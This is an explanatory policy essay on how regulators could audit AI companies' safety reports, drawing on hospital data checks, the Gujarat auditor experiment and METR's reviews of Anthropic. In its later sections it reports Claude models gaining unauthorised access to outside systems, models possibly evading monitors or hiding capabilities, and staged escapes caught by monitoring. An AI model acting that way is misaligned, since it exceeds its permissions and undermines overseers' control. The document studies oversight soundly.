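The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, already checks self-reported figures on a large scale. It pays hospitals more if they submit data on the quality of their care, then compares some of it with patients' medical records. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2028 Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Guide* (2026) describes the current procedure.

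1. CMS selects up to 200 hospitals at random and targets up to 200 others.
2. From each hospital's submissions, it randomly picks up to eight cases per quarter that staff compiled by reading medical records. It also picks up to eight per quarter that software extracted from electronic records.
3. The hospital has 30 days to send the complete medical records.
4. Reviewers work out the answer again from each record and compare it with the hospital's.
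5. CMS calculates the share of answers that match, with a confidence interval for each of the two kinds of data. A hospital passes if the upper end of both intervals is at least 75%.

A hospital that fails loses a quarter of its annual payment increase and its place in a separate programme that adjusts payments for quality. For fiscal 2027, the increase is 2.3%, a projected 3.2% rise in hospitals' costs minus 0.9 points for productivity (CMS, 2026). A quarter of the 3.2% would be 0.8 points, or $800,000 for a hospital that receives $100 million from Medicare under these rates.

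The pass mark is lenient because only the upper end of a hospital's confidence interval has to reach 75%. CMS explained in 2022 that a hospital with an interval from 66% to 97% passes, though CMS may target it the following year. With an ordinary 95% interval, a hospital could pass with 19 matches out of 32. If the lower end had to reach 75%, it would need 28. The rule protects good hospitals from bad luck in a small sample, but it also lets a hospital with many errors pass. A larger sample would reduce both problems.

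Targeting helps CMS look where errors are most likely. *Overview of FY 2027 Inpatient Data Validation Efforts for Hospitals Selected Randomly* (Feilmeier, 2024) lists the grounds for targeting a hospital, which include a failed check the year before, abnormal or rapidly changing data, late submissions, and three years without a check. The outpatient programme relies more on random selection, with 450 hospitals chosen at random and 50 targeted, according to eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations.

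Checking the cases a hospital submits can't reveal the ones it left out, but CMS's infection checks partly solve this. Under the 2024 rules that Feilmeier describes, CMS selected possible surgical infections from Medicare claims, which hospitals file to get paid. For other infections, a hospital had to list candidate cases and could not change the list after the deadline. If it sent no list, CMS could assign it up to 10 placeholder cases and score each as a failure. A hospital that failed the infection check received the worst possible score for the infection types CMS had checked.

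CMS's checks of hospital quality data have probably caught more careless errors than gaming. Almost 99% of the hospitals that CMS reviewed for payment year 2016 passed and six failed, according to HHS OIG's *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* (2017). CMS targeted no hospitals for suspicious data that year, and HHS OIG concluded that its selection method made gaming harder to find. HHS OIG said that CMS should have examined in depth 96 hospitals with odd patterns, according to Michigan Public's *Medicare Didn't Investigate Suspicious Reports of Hospital Infections* (2017). Those patterns could include improbably low infection rates or claims that nearly all infections began before the patient arrived.

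An AI regulator would have few enough companies to check every one each year, so it could check more records at each. At a true match rate of 75%, a sample of 32 records has a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with about four points for a sample of 400.

### Companies that know when an audit is coming

CMS also tells hospitals they have been selected before the period it checks is over. It announced its latest random selection on 12 June 2026, and the checks cover all of 2026, according to CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2029 Inpatient Hospitals Selected Randomly for Validation* (2026). A selected hospital could take extra care for the rest of the year. It could probably still correct its January to March data, because CMS typically allows changes for four and a half months after a quarter ends.

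Burnat and Davidson built a computer simulation, their benchmark for continuous monitoring, to study this kind of problem. A simulated company reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, which could represent six years of half-yearly reports. In some rounds an auditor compares the report with the true value and raises an alarm if the gap is larger than sampling error would explain. The company uses one of five tactics:

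- **Delay:** it reports the value from two rounds earlier.
- **Drift:** it adds five points to the true value every time.
- **Cherry-picking:** it calculates five estimates and reports the highest.
- **Attrition:** when the true value is below 40%, it adds five points and cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100.
- **Off-audit drift:** it reports honestly in rounds when it expects an audit and adds five points in the others.

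The table gives the average number of rounds that passed before the auditor detected three of these tactics, over 30 runs.

| Audit policy | Drift | Attrition | Off-audit drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |
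| Extra audits after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never | Never |

Attrition helps a company exaggerate because a smaller sample widens the auditor's margin of error. Near a true value of 50%, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 9.8 for a sample of 100, so a five-point exaggeration falls within the larger margin. Requiring a minimum sample size helps, unlike more frequent audits, but it would also penalise a company that legitimately has few cases.

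No policy in the table caught off-audit drift, because the company knew the schedule. When the auditor kept the four random rounds secret, a company that exaggerated in every round was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A company that guessed which rounds would be audited and behaved honestly in those was also caught in every run, after 2.1 rounds on average. An AI regulator should therefore choose which months to check only after the company has filed its figures for all of them.

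Audits held every third round caught cherry-picking in 2.7 rounds and delay in 6.4, using a rule that gives a false alarm in about 5% of audits of an honest company. After a correction that holds false alarms to about 5% over the whole series of audits, detection took 4.2 rounds for cherry-picking and 9.0 for delay.

These results all come from a simulation. The simulated auditor knows the true value exactly, which no real auditor does, and the simulated companies follow fixed tactics without weighing profits against penalties. Burnat and Davidson did not fit the simulation to real platforms, so it does not show how common these tactics are.

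### Scoring content by its worst version

A company can also report everything honestly but change the content that the auditor's software scores. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this for platforms that recommend content to children. Suppose an auditor's classifier gives every post a harm score from 0 to 1. The auditor averages the scores of everything children see, and the platform passes if the average is at most 0.20. The platform can lower its average by showing the same harmful video with a blander caption, or by replacing a hateful post with a paraphrase that the classifier scores lower.

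The main example has four harmless items, with scores from 0.05 to 0.14, and three harmful ones. Each harmful item comes in two versions that do equal harm.

| | Score of original | Score of disguised version | Score of both under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful item 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Harmful item 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Harmful item 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

If the auditor scores each version directly, the platform can show children only the disguised version of item 1. The platform's average score is then 0.15, so it passes even though everything it shows is harmful.

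In Burnat and Davidson's solution, the "semantic envelope", the auditor publishes groups of equivalent versions and gives every version the highest score in its group. Swapping equivalent versions then doesn't change the score, so the platform can lower its average only by showing less of the harmful material. Burnat and Davidson prove that any gentler scoring rule would either score equivalent versions differently or lower some version's original score.

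The new rule also gives a guarantee. Let *H* be the share of views that go to harmful content, *M* the average score under the new rule, and *α* the lowest score of any harmful group. Each harmful view adds at least *α* to the total, so *M* is at least *αH*, and

$$H \le \frac{M}{\alpha}$$

In the example, *α* is 0.85, so a platform that passes with an average of 0.20 can have a harmful share of at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5% of views. Under direct scoring, the lowest score of any harmful version is 0.10, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.20/0.10, or 200%. That ceiling does not limit the harmful share, which can never exceed 100%.

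A ceiling is a worst case, so the actual share of harmful views can be lower. When a simulated platform chose the most profitable mix that would pass, 7.4% of views were harmful under the new rule and 100% under direct scoring. Giving each version its group's average score was a compromise, with a ceiling of 42.1% and 14.6% of views harmful in the simulation.

The guarantee weakens if the auditor groups or labels some versions wrongly. If the chance of error for each version is at most *η*, the ceiling on expected harm becomes *M*/*α* + *η*. With *α* = 0.90 and *η* = 0.18, it rises from 22% to 40%. Limiting the average error rate isn't enough, because the platform could show mostly the versions the auditor got wrong. If the classifier barely recognises any version of some harmful item, *α* is close to zero and the ceiling is too high to be useful. The paper recommends leaving such groups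 out of the guarantee and reporting them separately.

The tests are synthetic, as in the companion paper. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, average harm was 100% under direct scoring and 11.6% under the new rule. Another test took its groups from HateCheck, a public set of examples for testing hate-speech detectors, but used invented scores. Harm in that test fell from 47.2% to 17.2%. The method doesn't cover a platform that invents versions outside the published groups, or one that lobbies the regulator over what counts as equivalent.

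A regulator could adapt the idea to classifier recall. It would group different wordings of the same dangerous request and count the request as caught only if the classifier flagged every wording. A company could then not raise its recall by filling the test with the wordings its classifier catches most easily.

### Reading conversations without exposing users

The privacy objection applies to several of these methods, because someone has to read users' conversations. Even with names removed, a few details about a job or an illness can identify a user.

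The privacy objection is weaker for conversations that company staff have already read, such as those behind a police referral, because an auditor who rereads them under the same confidentiality intrudes less. It is stronger for measuring recall, because auditors must open unflagged conversations to find the ones the company missed. A regulator can limit how many unflagged conversations auditors open by relying on the less intrusive options first.

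| Option | What the auditor sees | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests | Only conversations the auditor wrote | Find problems that the auditor didn't think of |
| Matching reference numbers | Numbers and dates | Find cases that nobody reported |
| Volunteers | Conversations that users agree to share | Represent people who decline |
| Screening by a language model | Chats that the model marks, plus a small random check | Reliably find cases that both the model and the classifier miss |
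| Secure reading room | Redacted chats on a company computer, with only totals leaving the room | Preserve all the context |
| Joint calculation on encrypted data | Only the result | Detect false data that a company puts in |

In a secure reading room, the auditor could first see a single message and open the rest of the conversation only if that message looked dangerous. The company would log every conversation the auditor opened so it could investigate any leak. If the auditor sampled 10,000 users from a service with 100 million, each user would have a one in 10,000 chance of being selected.

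Encrypted calculation would suit the comparison with police records, because a company and a police force could learn how many names appear on both lists without showing each other the rest. Burnat and Davidson cite a similar system that monitors hiring software for unfairness and has been deployed in industry. That system assumes that everyone follows the rules and enters true data, so it protects privacy but doesn't replace an audit.

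### Specimen disclosures

The invented figures below show how much a company could publish without revealing anything about a user. The first covers crisis referrals over a year. In California, most of it would have to appear outside the SB 243 report, which the law limits to a few items.

| Crisis referrals | |
|---|---|
| Notices issued | 52,000 |
| Different users who saw one | 31,000 of 2,000,000 |
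| Coverage | Users with a California account address, all products |
| Detector changes | More sensitive from 1 June; monthly totals attached |
| Sample of 500 users who saw a notice | 300 had expressed suicidal thoughts (60%) |
| Sample of 10,000 users who saw none | 4 had expressed suicidal thoughts |
| Seeded tests | 93 of 100 produced a notice; the company counted all 93 |

A regulator can estimate from the two samples that about 18,600 suicidal users saw a notice and about 790 did not, which makes recall about 96%. Because the second sample included only four such users, the number missed could be from about 200 to 2,000, and recall could be as low as 90%.

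The next two disclosures describe the same classifier, which screens for dangerous cybersecurity requests.

| Recall | |
|---|---|
| Result | 880 of 1,000 dangerous conversations flagged before a harmful answer (88%, range 86–90%) |
| Real cases | 510 of 600 (85%) |
| Synthetic cases | 370 of 400 (92.5%) |
| Threshold | Chosen on separate data; in use since 3 March |
| Other tests this year | Two, with results of 84% and 87% |
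| Requests flagged in all five wordings | 144 of 200 (72%) |
| Dangerous cases found through user complaints | Classifier had flagged 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Traffic screened | 97%; one developer interface excluded |

The 88% is accurate, but the other rows suggest that recall against a determined attacker is lower. A user who tries several wordings would get at least one past the classifier for 28% of the requests.

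| False positives | |
|---|---|
| Conversations screened | 100 million |
| Conversations flagged | 60,000 |
| Sample of 500 flags | 100 dangerous, so precision is 20% (range 17–24%) |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 0.05% |
| What happened after a flag | 59,000 refused answers, 1,000 suspended accounts |
| Appeals | 1,500, of which 900 succeeded |
| Harmless questions from security professionals | 80 of 2,000 flagged (4%) |
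| Recall at the same threshold | 88% |

The company calculates the classifier's false positive rate by dividing about 48,000 false alarms (80% of 60,000 flags) by the number of harmless conversations. The figures also show that security professionals' questions trigger the classifier about 80 times as often as an average harmless conversation does.

For incidents, the company reports near misses and describes how hard it looked.

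| Incidents | |
|---|---|
| All losses of control and unauthorised access, including near misses | 39 |
| Reportable under state law | 2 |
| Previous year's total | 21 under the current definition, 9 under the old one |
| Largest incident | 300 agents, one outside organisation affected |
| How the company learned of them | 26 from monitoring, 7 from old logs, 3 from outsiders, 3 from the auditor |
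| Median delay | 6 days from start to discovery, 2 more to notify those affected |
| Monitoring | 92% of 4.1 million agent-hours, up from 60% of 3.9 million |
| Staged escapes | Monitoring caught 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Auditor's check | Read all 410 security alerts that staff had dismissed; 3 were incidents |

Under a single definition, incidents rose from 21 to 39, an 86% increase. A reader who saw only the totals, 9 and 39, could conclude that they had more than quadrupled. Monitored hours rose by about 61%, so more monitoring may explain much of the increase, but incidents per monitored hour still rose by about 15%.

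## Who audits, with what access and what penalties

An auditor who samples sealed logs or plants test conversations can catch a company leaving things out, but the public benefits only if the auditor reports what it finds. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep quiet. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this conflict of interest affects what auditors report.

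### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant in the study hired and paid its own auditor. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was usually less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

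Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
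3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants kept the usual system. Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of those plants without telling the auditors in advance.

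| Readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false "compliant" readings by about 80%. Under the usual system, auditors had also reported 73% of readings for one air pollutant as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. English ambulance services' response times similarly bunched just under eight minutes.

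Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants responded to the new system by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of plants' readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

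Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

### What an AI regulator could copy

The repeat readings would probably be the easiest part to copy, because chat logs, unlike smoke, don't change between visits. A second auditor could relabel a random fifth of the conversations the first one read. If the first auditor had wrongly cleared five conversations, the second would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of rereading at least one of them. With ten, the chance would be 89%.

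A central pool of money for audits also seems practical. Public companies in the United States already pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects their auditors. AI developers could pay a similar levy, and the regulator could use the money to pay for the audits themselves.

Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier models, and some already work with several developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A regulator could still assign auditors from a short approved list. Even if the choice wasn't random, a company couldn't then dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome report.

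Paying auditors for accuracy suits questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a company counted a particular crisis referral. It would work badly for judgements about catastrophic risk, because there is no second measurement to compare them with. Auditors might then earn their bonuses by repeating one another's opinions.

All of this also needs a regulator that acts on what auditors find. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants. If it had ignored violations, the plants would have had little reason to care whether their audits were honest.

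### Four arrangements compared

None of the arrangements that AI companies and platforms had in December 2026 combines all of the Gujarat features.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor can see | Who can redact or delay | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that has traditionally relied on donations | Much of what an employee can see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | METR can publish; Anthropic decides what to change |
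| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI chose them; payment depends on each agreement | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | The assessors can publish; OpenAI decides what to change |
| White House commitments | Each company hires its own auditor | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | No legal penalty, because the commitments are voluntary |
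| EU platform audits | The platform chooses and pays | All relevant data and premises | The platform can redact the public version but must give regulators the full one | The platform must respond within a month; the European Commission can investigate and fine it |

Anthropic gives METR, an outside group, unusually broad access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The article also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

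Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under the company's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer. That is a sensible minimum, but it allows other conflicts of interest. Accenture, for example, has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude.

In November, OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Using four groups makes OpenAI less dependent on one group's judgement, but the agreed scopes can leave gaps. If none of them covers crisis referrals, for instance, nobody will check the number the company reports for them.

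The White House commitments come from an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know exactly what those auditors should check.

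Of the four, only the EU's audits are required by law. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have provided related consulting services in the previous 12 months. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company must adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why not. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. ChatGPT will come under these rules in January 2027.

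A platform that picks and pays its own auditor is in much the same position as a plant under Gujarat's usual system. The EU's independence rules are stricter than Gujarat's were, and large accounting firms have more reputation to lose. But no one routinely repeats a random share of the auditors' work, so it is hard to know whether those differences are enough.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

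Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight linked claims about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. For example, it argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that the company would probably stop most of the harm they might attempt. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

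In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

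A regulator who heard only that METR agreed with the rating would be misled, because limited capabilities are only a temporary reason for reassurance. Anthropic keeps releasing more capable models, so the same rating next year would need different evidence.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold each one, since describing how a model evaded a monitor could help an attacker. But the cuts also made the safeguards look better, and people who read only the public version could not correct for that.

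METR's review was fairly light, and its terms were weak. METR relied entirely on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. METR wrote the review before it got its employee-like access.

In November, METR published a review of another part of the same report, this time with much deeper access. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

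By that indicator, the public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. In the private version, Anthropic also said that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

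The public still can't check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could have helped other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. That is much better than undisclosed redactions, but readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

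Unfavorable findings have sometimes led Anthropic to revise its reports. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claims about automated research. Anthropic then proposed changes, and METR (2026) published its original review, an updated review and an explanation of the differences. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what a company changed under criticism, but Anthropic had no obligation to change anything.

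An outside review can also prompt a company to find problems itself. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR noticed some that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

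Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another incident as serious. This makes it less likely that many incidents were missed, though Claude may share some blind spots with the models it was checking.

### Assurance levels

Outsiders can conclude much more from some of these reviews than from others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

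| Level | What the audit involves | Standing, according to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly covers particular systems | The best of current practice; a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
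| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and wider coverage of systems and decision-making | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review seems to reach AAL-1 at most, because its only evidence was the company's internal report. Employee-like access could support an audit closer to AAL-2. Neither kind of audit could rule out that a company had hidden records from its auditor.

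Suppose a company reports 95% recall for a safety classifier. An AAL-1 auditor might confirm that the company calculated the figure correctly from its test set. An AAL-2 auditor could also interview staff about how they built the test set and look for less favourable tests that the company didn't publish. A regulator that saw only the word "audited" would not know which level of audit the company had undergone.

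Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to expire automatically when those conditions change, for example when the company retrains a classifier. They recommend that auditors choose their own metrics instead of only verifying the company's. The paper's contributors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason for governments to get other opinions on how much auditing they need.

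### Punishing false reports, not high numbers

A regulator that fines companies for reporting many incidents will teach them to report fewer. Let *c* be what it costs a company to report an incident, including bad publicity and lawsuits. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator discovers an omission, and *L* the penalty for one. A company that cares only about money will report the incident if

$$c < p\,L$$

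If the penalty for hiding an incident is $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, and the chance of being caught is 5%, the company will hide any incident that would cost it more than $50,000 to report. Better audits that raise the chance of being caught to 50% would raise that threshold to $500,000. Fining the company $100,000 for each incident it reports would give it more reason to hide them. With a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty for hiding an incident would then have to exceed $2 million to make reporting the less expensive choice, even if reporting had no other cost.

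Many people at AI companies have better motives than this, but the formula still shows why regulators need both audits and penalties. Large fines deter very little if nobody is likely to discover the omission.

A regulator can still punish harm under other laws, but it should avoid penalties that depend on the reported count, because the company with the best monitoring would pay the most. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that the company hadn't noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is. If such disclosures led directly to fines, other companies would have less reason to look for their own gaps.

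Penalties for incomplete reports can also cover accurate but misleading reports, which penalties for false statements can't. For example, an operator might accurately report 40,000 crisis referrals without saying how many users it has. If the law required the number of users, leaving it out would be a violation. The regulator could let companies correct honest mistakes within 30 days without a fine, then charge a daily fine for each missing figure, and keep the largest penalties for people who knowingly submit false figures.

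In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine did not depend on the amount of harmful content on X.

Fines alone may not deter the largest companies. Cruise, for example, lost far more from its suspended permits than from its penalties for incomplete crash reports. Regulators could also hold executives personally responsible. Since 2002, the chief executives of US public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. An AI executive who had to sign a safety report would probably ask more questions about how staff produced the figures.

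### Whistleblower protection

Employees often know about omissions that an auditor would struggle to find, such as a test that the company ran and never published. If employees can report these safely, *p* rises without more audits.

California's SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. It also requires an anonymous internal channel for reports. But these protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not cover an engineer on another team, or a contractor who labels conversations about suicide.

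California also has a general law that protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. That law may not protect someone who reveals a misleading figure, because publishing only the best of ten test results may be legal. Disclosure requirements would also strengthen whistleblower protection. If a company had to list every test it ran, an employee who revealed a missing one would be reporting a violation.

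Rewarding whistleblowers could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Under the same rule, a $1 million penalty would bring a whistleblower at most $300,000, which may not persuade an engineer with valuable shares in the company to come forward. Rewards can also attract weak or malicious claims, so the regulator would need staff to sort through them.

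### Secrecy, cost and captured auditors

Companies object that audits could expose trade secrets. The argument is strong for the evidence METR saw about the speed of Anthropic's research, since a rival could learn from it. It is much weaker for the figures that most of these laws cover, because a competitor gains little from learning that a classifier missed 40 of 1,000 suicidal users. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive information on site to part of the audit team, and giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

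*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that giving auditors private access isn't enough. Companies make few claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. If the evidence stays private, other experts can't criticise an auditor's judgement or develop better standards. This is a good reason to publish as much as possible about catastrophic risk. It applies less to counts and error rates, which an auditor can check against a fixed definition.

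Audits also create security risks, because each additional person with access could leak information or lose a laptop. Having auditors use company equipment reduces this risk, but it may let the company see which records they open. Auditors who plant test conversations should therefore use their own devices to do so. Most checks of safety figures don't require access to a model's weights, which are the most dangerous information to leak.

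Cost is a more serious objection for small operators than for large ones. Reading 10,000 conversations at one a minute takes about 170 hours, or $17,000 at $100 an hour. That is a trivial expense for a frontier developer but might not be for a small companion app. California's legislature dropped the audits from SB 243 after the industry complained about costs. It could instead have exempted small operators or paid for their audits from a common pool. Cheap audits can also be worthless, as in Gujarat, where an honest audit cost nearly twice the going rate.

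The hardest objection is that auditors may become too close to the companies they check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest. METR also has a small staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

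METR has published criticism of Anthropic several times this year, including a finding that Anthropic's misalignment report was inadequate. But METR could still lose the access its work depends on if it published a sufficiently damaging report, so its incentives differ from those of an assigned auditor. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives matter at least as much as character, since the same audit firms reported more honestly once plants could no longer choose or pay them.

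Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away. To give AI auditors the same protection, a law would have to guarantee their access and let only the regulator remove them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body like the PCAOB that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Such a body could rerun a random share of each auditor's checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat.
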